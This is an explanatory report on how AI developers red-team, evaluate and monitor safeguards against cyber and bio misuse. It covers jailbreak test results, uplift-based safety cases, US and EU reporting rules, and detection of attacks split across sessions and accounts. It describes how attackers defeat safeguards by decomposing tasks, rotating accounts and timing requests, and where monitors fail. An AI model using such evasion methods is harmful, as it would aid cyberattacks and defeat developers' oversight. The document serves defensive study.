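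An open reporting programme after launch can catch jailbreaks that earlier tests missed. According to Anthropic, outside researchers have been able to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 since July through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws. But someone who finds a jailbreak and wants to use or sell it has no reason to report it.

### Comparing the results

The result that looked best for defenders came in January 2026. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the American security think tank CNAS, reports that testers made 198,000 attempts to break Anthropic's defences over more than 1,700 hours and found no universal jailbreak, only narrower ones.

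Three months later, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber queries OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic conversations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

| Safeguards tested | Testers | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's defences, January | Red-teamers | Over 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, some narrower ones |
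| GPT-5.5, April | AISI | Within 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5, June | AISI | A few hours, then about two days | Single answers, then some agentic steps |
| Fable-like safeguards on Opus 4.8, June | Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
| Fable 5, June | Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Fable 5.1, September | Trajectory Labs | 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak, no full exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
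| Astra, September | OpenAI's automated search | At least 200,000 GPU-hours | Further jailbreaks that gave help with exploits |
| Astra, September | Four outside firms | Not published | None that qualified |

The ratio of 1,700 hours to six is not a reliable measure of the relative strength of Anthropic's safeguards, because the testers and models were different and attack methods had improved in between. AISI published a stronger automated method in February, and CNAS credits it with making jailbreaks easier to find. The table suggests that the testers' skill matters more than the number of attempts, since a few hours of AISI's work on Fable 5 produced more than the private bounty's 2,000 submissions did.

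AISI's result on Fable 5 seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of the model. AISI's first jailbreak got answers to offensive cyber queries in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, an extended version sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of malicious agentic work. AISI couldn't yet get the model to complete long tasks reliably, and was still working on the attack when Fable 5 launched.

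The two accounts are compatible under Anthropic's definition, which requires a universal jailbreak to unblock most or all cyber tasks. Many of those tasks take a long series of steps, and AISI's method did not reliably get through them. Someone who counted only single answers could reasonably call the same method universal, or close to it. AISI called its GPT-5.5 jailbreak universal but did not use the word in its interim statement on Fable 5.

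Anthropic also claimed that all jailbreaks reported by then were minor, which is harder to assess. It uses "minor" for jailbreaks that don't reach the core harmful behaviour it wants to block. Answers about exploitation might reach that behaviour, depending on how much they gave an expert beyond what other models could provide, and AISI's short statement doesn't cover this.

In September, Anthropic made the weaker claim that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. Its example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack, so a universal jailbreak that took specialists weeks to develop might not count as critical.

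### What a failure to find anything proves

Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate could be zero, but it could also be small enough that the testers were unlucky. The usual 95% upper limit is the success rate p at which n independent attempts would all fail only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3/n.

If 1,000 attempts all fail, the upper limit on the success rate is about 0.3%, because at any higher rate more than 95% of such tests would have found at least one success. Even at 0.3%, an attacker who makes another 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

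| Attempts without a success | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of success in 1,000 further attempts at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3% |
| 198,000 | 0.0015% | 1.5% |

The last column gives the chance of a success if the true rate is the highest one the test failed to rule out. The true rate may be much lower, so the column isn't a forecast. After 1,000 failed attempts, someone who began by considering every rate equally likely would put the chance of a success in the next 1,000 at about 50%. Someone with good reason to expect strong safeguards would put it lower.

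Even if every attempt in a test fails, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did could still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, whatever the size of the test. To bring that upper estimate below 1% for an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts, the testers would need almost 300,000 attempts without a success. Few organizations could pay people to make that many serious attempts, so there is good reason to use automated attackers as well.

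The same reasoning works for time. If a team has a constant chance of success per hour and finds nothing in T hours, the average time it needs could be as short as T/3. The 20 hours that 10a Labs spent on ransomware are therefore consistent with an average of less than seven hours. Trajectory Labs' 74 hours on Fable 5.1 rule out an average below about 25 hours for a full exploit from that model alone, and January's 1,700 hours rule out an average below about 570 hours for a universal jailbreak. To show that top experts would need at least three full days (72 hours) on average, a developer would need about 216 hours of their work without a success. However, experts learn as they go, so results from the first hours of a test may not predict results in the hundredth.

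All these limits assume independent attempts, but testers often try many versions of one idea. If 1,000 attempts consist of 50 versions each of 20 ideas, and the versions of each idea succeed or fail together, the testers have in effect made 20 independent attempts. The upper limit is then about 14% per idea instead of 0.3%. A developer could make its null results more informative by reporting the number of distinct approaches tried as well as the number of prompts.

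More importantly, the limit applies only to the kind of attempt that the testers made. The 198,000 attempts in January can't set a limit on the success rate of a method that AISI published in February. Attempts through a chat window are also a poor guide to how often automated attacks would succeed, and attempts by people hoping for a prize are a poor guide to what a salaried state team could do in a year.

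A limit also applies only to the safeguards that the testers attacked. In November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded the models in the table. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 has strong cyber safeguards, but they block far fewer requests than those of Fable 5.1, so we can't assume the September results apply to them. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in December with the model's cyber safeguards off, so that test didn't measure how well they resist attack.

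## Deciding whether the protection is enough and showing it to outsiders

After red-teaming, the company still has to decide whether to release the model. A result such as January's 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak isn't enough to make that decision, because the harm also depends on how many people will try to bypass the safeguards, how much the model would help them and how long a bypass would last. Outsiders have a harder job checking the decision because they see only part of the evidence.

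### Five steps to a decision

In February 2025 the AI Security Institute set out its principles for evaluating safeguards as a five-step process:

1. State what the safeguards have to achieve, against which attackers and under which assumptions.
2. List the planned safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful help out of the system, some keep attackers from using the system at all, and some keep the protection effective as attacks change.
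3. Collect evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, for example from red teaming, fixed sets of prompts and automated attacks. Outsiders should gather the evidence or check it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were good enough at launch.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify saying that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them.

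AISI also sees value in showing the justification to relevant third parties and publishing a version of it, with redactions if necessary.

The last step is the hardest because a developer can follow the first four and still not know how much evidence is enough. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes what is missing as a threshold, which consists of a measure of how well the safeguards work and the value that is good enough for a given level of risk. In May 2025, AISI and several collaborators proposed one way to find this threshold.

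### The example safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a deployment stays below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm. The novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

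The developer wants to show that the assistant doesn't raise the expected harm above a threshold, T, which could be a number of deaths or a sum of money per year. It makes three claims to support this. The first is that the assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along one known pathway. The second is that the risk from that pathway stays below T as long as the safeguards work and the developer follows its own policies. The third is that the safeguards will stay in place.

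Most of the work goes into the claim about the pathway, which breaks down into smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Only one pathway matters | Experts' assessment of tests of the model's dangerous capabilities |
| The test requests resemble what novices would ask | Expert judgement |
| The safeguards in the test are a fair stand-in for the real ones | They differ only in how often the developer patches them, and experts judge that the difference doesn't matter |
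| The red team is better than the novices and wants to win | Members have a record of evading safeguards, earn large sums for success and own no shares in the developer |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Arguments that the model isn't faking good behaviour and that nobody has a plausible motive to tamper with its training data |
| The test doesn't overstate how much bans slow attackers down | A separate team tries to get around the identity checks, and experts allow for illegal methods that the team can't use |
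| The calculation doesn't understate the risk, now or after a sudden collapse of the safeguards | Expert judgement of the inputs and assumptions |
| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | Its written policies |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Its written policies, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be able and willing to remove them |

A critic can challenge such a table one row at a time. The row about correcting a deployment within a month is an obvious place to start, because a written policy doesn't show that the developer can meet that deadline. A dated record of past repairs would be much better evidence. A developer without one could run drills before release, as Clymer and colleagues suggest, and publish how long they took.

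### From red-team effort to expected harm

The safety case centres on a calculation that Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers the pathway, and each red-teamer tries to get them answered. The developer grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the answer from the model without safeguards). It then plots how many requests each red-teamer got answered against the time they spent evading safeguards. Red-teamers may start with the easiest requests, which real attackers often couldn't do, so the result should err towards overstating the risk.

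During this test, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them but lets them continue, since real bans would waste their time and make the results erratic. For each ban it would have made, it adds to the red-teamer's total the time that a separate team needed to get a new account. If a new account takes three days and a red-teamer would have lost four accounts, the developer adds 12 days.

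The next step is to estimate the expected yearly harm, R, along the pathway:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The integral averages that chance over patient and impatient attackers. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the harm that the assistant adds, which the developer compares with T.

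Experts can estimate p(t) for an unprotected model from capability tests. Safeguards then slow the attacker down, which the uplift model expresses as

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

An attacker with an unprotected model gets Q answers a day, so r answers take r/Q days. Safeguards add E(r), the red team's estimate of the extra time needed to evade them for those r answers. Suppose Q is five, so 100 answers take 20 days, and evading the safeguards takes another 40. The attacker now needs 60 days to get the same 100 answers. Someone who gives up after 30 days will have only 50 answers, and the same chance of success as after 10 days with an unprotected model.

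### The weakest assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model:

1. Attackers succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
3. Attempts are independent of each other.
4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Safeguards make attackers slower but don't change what they ask for or in what order.
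6. Attackers want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

They admit that some of these are false, but argue that a developer can choose its inputs so that any error overstates the risk.

That seems feasible for a biological project, where the attacker has to return to the laboratory between questions. For a cyber attack, the first and sixth assumptions look very weak. GPT-6.2 Astra typically got through AISI's simulated network in less than a day, so a two-week minimum is far too long. Counting answers per day also means little when one successful bypass can cover a whole attack. The safety case relies on the sixth assumption for its test conditions. The hypothetical developer patches its safeguards after every three successful requests in the test but only once a day in real use. It justifies this by saying that a novice can't use more than three answers a day, but an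 attacker with a model that writes exploits could use hundreds.

The argument would fail even with more cautious inputs. If an attack can succeed within a day, a developer that allows up to a month for repairs has no protection for most of that month. Clymer and colleagues accept that their case is hard to make where a few requests can do great harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open question. A cyber version could keep the same claims, but the developer would need to finish repairs within hours or be able to cut off access during them.

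The third assumption fails as soon as somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, because many attackers then succeed for the same reason. Clymer and colleagues simulate this case separately, with attackers starting at random times and the safeguards collapsing completely on a chosen day. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because novices who had just gained full access still had a lot of work to do. A one-month limit on repairs was therefore short enough. But the simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which is hard to believe.

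The case also covers only novices. A developer can plausibly hire red-teamers who are better than a novice with $30,000, but it would struggle to show that they are better than a salaried state team with a year to work.

### A worked example

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that 1,000 people a year attempt a certain attack. Without the model, 5% of them succeed, which makes 50 successful attacks. With an unprotected model, 20% succeed, which makes 200, so the model adds 150.

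Now suppose safeguards make 90% of the attackers give up on the model and go back to their old methods. The 900 who give up succeed 45 times and the 100 who persist succeed 20 times, for a total of 65, which is 15 more than without the model.

Then somebody finds a bypass that removes the protection for everyone for one month. That month accounts for 12.5 successes, a twelfth of 150, and the other eleven account for 13.75, so the year's total rises from 15 to about 26.

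| Time per year with the safeguards broken | Successful attacks added by the model |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| One day | 15.4 |
| One week | 17.6 |
| One month | 26 |
| Three months | 49 |
| All year | 150 |

If the developer can accept at most 20 added successes a year, the safeguards can be out of action for about 13 days in total that year. One two-week bypass would exceed that limit, as would two one-week bypasses.

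Stronger safeguards can only partly make up for slow repairs. If 95% of the attackers gave up instead of 90%, a year with one broken month would still add about 19 successes. Even if the safeguards were perfect for the other eleven months, the broken month would add 12.5. Halving the broken time to two weeks, without improving the safeguards, would bring the total down to about 21.

The 13 days start when attackers begin to use the bypass, not when the developer hears about it. If attackers use it for ten days before anyone notices and the repair takes two, cutting the repair to one day only shortens the exposure from 12 days to 11. Detecting the bypass sooner would help far more. A release decision therefore has to account for how quickly the developer would notice a failure as well as how quickly it could fix one.

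At least two of the example's assumptions favor the developer. The first is that the number of attackers stays the same after the bypass becomes known. If the news doubled that number for that month, the year's total would be about 39. The second is that the people who persist are no more skilled than those who give up. Suppose instead that the 100 who persist would succeed 25% of the time without the model and 50% with it. The model would then add 25 successes in a year with no bypass, even though the safeguards still turn away 90% of attackers.

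### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Nobody has counted the people who would attempt such an attack, or measured how many of them a refusal would deter. A developer that wants to release its model can choose inputs that make the risk look acceptable, and a formula may make this guesswork look more scientific than it is.

Small changes in the assumptions make a big difference. With the same 1,000 attackers and 5% succeeding unaided, the number of added successes ranges from 1.5 to 70 if the success rate with an unprotected model is between 10% and 40% and the share who give up is between 80% and 97%. Both ends of the range are defensible, so the result could fall on either side of a limit of 20.

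Clymer and colleagues concede much of this. They call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and advise caution where a safety case depends heavily on the model's details. They reply that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, because the developer has to make the decision anyway. They also warn against handling the uncertainty by assuming the worst everywhere, since an evaluation that is always "crying wolf" would burden companies for no good reason.

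The reply is convincing for only some uses of the numbers. A calculation with a range of 1.5 to 70 can't show that the risk is below 20, and outsiders shouldn't believe a developer that offers it as proof. But some conclusions hold across the whole range. A month with broken safeguards adds as much harm as five months with working ones if 80% of attackers normally give up, and as much as 33 if 97% do. Neither the number of attackers nor their success rates affect that ratio. So a developer can be confident that fast repair matters, and matters more the better its safeguards normally work, without knowing how many attacks there will be. The calculation also lets outsiders see which inputs to dispute, which is difficult when a company says only that its safeguards are robust.

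### Setting the triggers before release

Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that follows three policies. It doesn't release a model whose estimated risk is above the threshold. It keeps red-teaming after release and lets the testers search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as real attackers would. If an evaluation predicts that the risk will pass the threshold, it strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

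Developers should settle the details of that last policy before release. Once customers depend on a model, every day offline costs money, and the people deciding will only half understand the attack. The developer in the worked example, with its 13 days, might decide in advance to limit exploit writing to approved users if a bypass restores most of the model's ability and no tested fix is in use after three days, and to take the model offline if the misuse continues for another three days.

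Many companies have at least a general commitment of this kind. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, compares the published policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. Under its own policy, OpenAI can't release a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development.

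OpenAI had to apply the stricter rule in August 2026, and did so before it was certain that Astra was Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company began to move work with Astra into isolated environments with restricted network access, added protection against theft of the model, and paused internal activities that didn't yet meet the new requirements. It also scaled up testing of the safeguards.

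On 1 September OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over the previous several weeks. The delays were partly about misuse, but OpenAI was also strengthening its protection against unauthorized actions by the model itself, and it had paused some training for two weeks after a separate security incident. It then judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released Astra, at first limiting advanced cyber work to a small group of testers.

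The case shows that a trigger set in advance can work. OpenAI published the first version of its policy in December 2023, long before it had a model like Astra, and the policy led it to hold back a valuable product on a suspicion. The decision to go ahead is much harder for outsiders to check than the decision to stop, because "sufficiently" is a judgement and the announcement attaches no number to it. OpenAI promises that a round-the-clock team will investigate new jailbreaks, but it sets no maximum repair time and names no discovery that would lead it to restrict or withdraw Astra.

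### What European regulators can demand

The EU's rules are the most detailed. Its AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, new models have had to meet the rules since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the institute also hosts, applies only to the most advanced models, and its drafters expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies.

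Before releasing a model, a company that follows the code carries out a full risk assessment and decides whether the risks are acceptable. It has to leave room for error, including the chance that someone gets around the safeguards. The risk estimate can be in words or numbers, so the company doesn't have to produce figures like those in the worked example. If the risks aren't acceptable, or soon won't be, the company must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, then improve its safeguards and assess the risks again.

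The company explains its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the company has to justify its claim that the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. This comes close to requiring the company to set triggers in advance, although it chooses the conditions itself. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later.

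The company must also update the report if something seriously undermines the justification, such as a near miss or a better testing method. It must update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed. It sends each update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it.

Incidents have their own deadlines, which depend on the harm that the model helped to cause.

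| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

After the first report, the company sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. The company can leave its analysis of the root cause, including any way around the safeguards, for the later reports.

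If a criminal group used a jailbroken model to wreck a water company's pumps, the developer would probably have two days to report the incident, starting when it learned that its model was involved. If nobody connected the attack with the model for three months, a report made then would still be on time.

A jailbreak that hasn't caused any known harm isn't on the list. The company may have to update its report because of one, but the code only requires it to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time". In the worked example, the developer used up its allowance for the year in 13 days. A regulator that wants to know about dangerous jailbreaks before attackers use them would need a deadline for reporting those too.

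The code also gives independent evaluators some rights. After release, companies must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similar to one already judged safe. A company can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. These rights may be more useful to the public than the companies' reports, because the full reports go to the AI Office and companies publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

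### What American governments can demand

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies heavily on promises that companies write themselves. As METR explains, a large developer must publish and comply with a framework that includes its thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

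The duty to comply lets the state enforce a company's voluntary policy, but it doesn't make a vague policy more specific. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe that new laws increasingly build on these policies, and they assess twelve of the policies against 65 criteria to find out what each one commits its company to. A company that promises to fix serious bypasses within a week could break the law by taking a month, but it probably wouldn't if it had promised only "appropriate" action.

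New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. That is a small sum for companies of this size, so the publicity may worry them more than the fine.

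Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also takes effect at the start of 2027. It adds a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers, the first such requirement in any American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check claims that outsiders now have to take on trust, such as how long the last ten repairs took. But the audits don't begin until 2028, more than a year after the release of the first model that OpenAI rated Critical.

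The federal government has chosen a voluntary system. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, reproduced in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rejects "overly burdensome regulation". According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, government agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order rules out using any of this to create a mandatory licence, so it places no legal duty on developers to assess a model, update the assessment or report an incident by any date.

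Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported that the agencies had 60 days to carry out their instructions. By early August the framework was ready for companies to see, but the White House did not plan to publish it, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers. The public and much of the industry don't know the thresholds or who the trusted partners are.

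Keeping some of this secret makes sense, since a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers, but it is much harder to see why a small developer shouldn't know whether the framework covers its next model.

Early access also doesn't guarantee that anyone tests the safeguards. The order's classified test measures what a model can do. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, said in a May 2026 announcement of new testing agreements that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. That is the right way to measure a capability, but judging the safeguards requires a separate test with them on, like the one CAISI ran on Fable 5.

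## Monitoring use and acting on accounts

Developers can't fix a bypass they haven't noticed, so they also have to review how people have used the model. They can compare this week's conversations with last month's, connect accounts that seem unrelated, and pass the worst cases to a human reviewer.

### What single requests don't reveal

OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools". A user might ask about a network in ChatGPT, write a scanning program in Codex and analyse the results through the API under another name.

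Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much splitting up a task helps attackers. They divided two harmful projects, a phishing kit and a Molotov cocktail, into smaller tasks and gave these to nine models in a single prompt, one after another in the same conversation, or each in a fresh session. An attempt counted as a success if the combined results contained at least half of what the project required. Over 1,080 runs, the success rate rose from 18.7% with a single prompt to 26% within one conversation and 37.4% across separate sessions. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures. The effect varied between models, and splitting up the tasks gave attackers no meaningful advantage against GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

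Real cases show the same weakness when attackers split their work across accounts or sessions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian operator who built surveillance malware using free accounts in 16 organizations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the operator spread the work over smaller sessions. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* describes an earlier case in which Russian-speaking malware developers used temporary email accounts for one-off ChatGPT sessions and made small improvements in each.

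Some users repeatedly send requests near the same boundary between what is allowed and what is blocked. One blocked request is weak evidence against a user, but repeated blocks can be stronger evidence. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests a month will get about one flag, and if the mistakes are random, fewer than one such user in a million will get ten in a month.

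False flags aren't random. A penetration tester who runs the same kind of test every day may trigger the same false flag every day. Counting flags therefore can't distinguish attackers from defenders, although it does separate persistent users from those flagged by chance.

### From stored signals to a human reviewer

The first step is to keep useful records. Prompts and answers show what a user was trying to do, and classifier flags show what to review. Account records, including email addresses, login locations and request rates, can matter just as much. Sometimes the content reveals the organization behind an account. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation that had ChatGPT edit its internal work reports, which revealed how the operators tried to stay hidden.

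Next, the developer has to condense thousands of messages into a form it can assess. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains how Anthropic did this for 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigations had identified the accounts. Anthropic summarized each account's activity, extracted the attack techniques and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attacker behavior. This produced 13,873 observations.

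Anthropic then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on activity in its chat service, coding tool and API. The score adds up the threat the user seems to pose, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact.

Adding an account's scores for threat, the model's contribution and impact works better than multiplying them. Suppose an account scores, out of ten, nine for threat, eight for the model's contribution and zero for impact because nobody has found a victim yet. Multiplying gives zero, so the account looks harmless. Adding gives 17 out of 30, which keeps the account on the list while there may still be time to prevent an attack. The total ranks cases for attention and doesn't estimate the chance that an attack will succeed.

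The number of techniques an account used was a poor warning sign, explaining only about 7% of the variation in risk scores (a correlation of 0.27). Technical skill was about as weak a guide. The type of activity was more informative. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between machines inside a network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. All the accounts in the study had already been banned, so it can't show how well the score separates attackers from innocent users.

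The developer also tries to link accounts that belong to the same operation. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly been used to send phishing messages. Anthropic connected about 70 apparently independent news sites to one operator because they shared hosting infrastructure. It also traced another account's logins to proxies, which hide a user's location, and found that a banned group of accounts had used the same ones.

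Links between accounts can be misleading. Anthropic associated nine accounts with a Russian team developing a drone swarm, but the team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Strangers can also use the same commercial proxy. A shared connection is a reason to look more closely, but a ban needs evidence of how each account was used.

Human review usually comes after automated review because reviewers' time is scarce. If a service flags 10,000 accounts a month and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take 5,000 hours, which requires about 30 full-time reviewers. If an automated review can clear 95% of the accounts, two reviewers are enough. At OpenAI, an account that crosses a risk threshold may go to a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a person.

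### How well can software detect split-up tasks?

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* argues that a monitor has to track activity across conversations, because no single prompt may reveal the misuse. The 2025 paper gives the example of someone trying to get a remote job under a false identity.

Isak and Dressman's answer is an inventory. Experts first list the components of each type of attack. After every session, the system marks which components the user obtained, and it never removes a mark. It flags the user once the inventory contains a chosen share of the components for any attack. With four components and a threshold of 75%, a phishing project might look like this:

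| Session | What the user obtained | Components so far |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A copy of a company's login page | 1 of 4 |
| 4 to 30 | Travel plans and spreadsheet formulas | 1 of 4 |
| 31 | A program that sends email | 2 of 4 |
| 58 | A password-reset message | 3 of 4, so the system flags the user |

The 27 harmless sessions do not affect the result. This is the main advantage over a system that compresses a user's history into a summary, which has to select what to keep before it is clear what will matter. In tests on 336 scenarios, a detector that relied on such summaries became worse at telling attackers from ordinary users as harmless sessions diluted the evidence.

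The inventory also has weaknesses. It can detect only attacks that experts have listed. In the tests, each attacker kept to one user ID, unlike the Iranian operator with 16 organizations. Because the marks are permanent, a web developer could innocently collect all four components over several years. Deleting old marks would make this less likely, but an attacker could then avoid detection by waiting between requests.

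Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested the narrower ability to detect a task split up within one long conversation. Their main test of this used 1,165 simulated conversations, 582 of them harmful. Attackers split their goals into three to thirteen requests. Seventeen versions of a monitor read the conversations, most of them language models that rated how suspicious each step was.

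The researchers' own monitors, which assessed what the AI agent was doing and not only the topic of the text, scored well on the usual measure, at 0.95. This means they would rate a randomly chosen harmful conversation higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 95% of the time.

However, all the monitors were poor at raising the alarm at the right moment. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would have interrupted apparently harmless work. An alarm at message 71 could still have led to a ban, but it would have been too late to stop the theft.

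The false-positive limit is another reason for caution. Pramod and colleagues measured how many attacks a monitor caught while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless conversations. On a service with 10 million harmless conversations a month, a 10% rate would produce a million false flags a month. A monitor this imprecise could help rank accounts already under suspicion, but its flags alone would not be enough to justify a ban.

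### The ladder of responses

OpenAI's response to a suspicious account depends on the product, the circumstances and how serious the concern is. The responses listed in its system card for Astra differ greatly in how much they would harm an innocent user.

| Response | Cost to a wrongly suspected user |
|---|---|
| Additional monitoring | Less privacy, but no loss of help |
| Stricter blocking | More refusals of dual-use work |
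| Prompt to apply for trusted access | Paperwork and a wait |
| No access to advanced cyber or biology capabilities | Loss of the model's most useful help in that field |
| Suspension or ban | Loss of all work on the account, including unrelated work |

OpenAI may act against dual-use work if it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation towards harm. In cybersecurity, that pattern can include repeated attempts to chain exploits or to search for vulnerabilities on a large scale. In biology, it can include repeated requests for practical help beyond what the policy allows.

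When a business builds on the model, the model's developer needs to apply the ladder to each of the business's customers separately, which is the purpose of OpenAI's identifiers for end users. Without them, if one of a coding assistant's 20,000 users prepares an intrusion, the developer has to either tolerate the intruder or cut off the other 19,999 users as well.

The identifier is optional, and it works only if the company assigns it honestly and keeps it the same over time, which a dishonest reseller has good reason not to do. Anthropic found one account that was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them used Claude to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. A risk score for that account would have mixed the behaviour of all its customers.

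When someone misuses a stolen API key, banning the account would punish its owner, who is a victim. Cancelling the key stops the thief and lets the owner continue with a new one.

### Three campaigns

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

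Each task looked legitimate by itself, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak the operation made several requests per second, far faster than a person could work. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. Banning accounts one by one stops some harm early, but it may warn the operators before investigators have found the other accounts. Anthropic doesn't say when the operation began, so outsiders can't calculate how long it went unnoticed.

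Afterwards, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began to build prototypes for detecting autonomous attacks earlier. The later study of banned accounts showed why this was necessary. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It was unusual because it linked the techniques into a largely automatic operation. Anthropic is now developing signals for that kind of behaviour.

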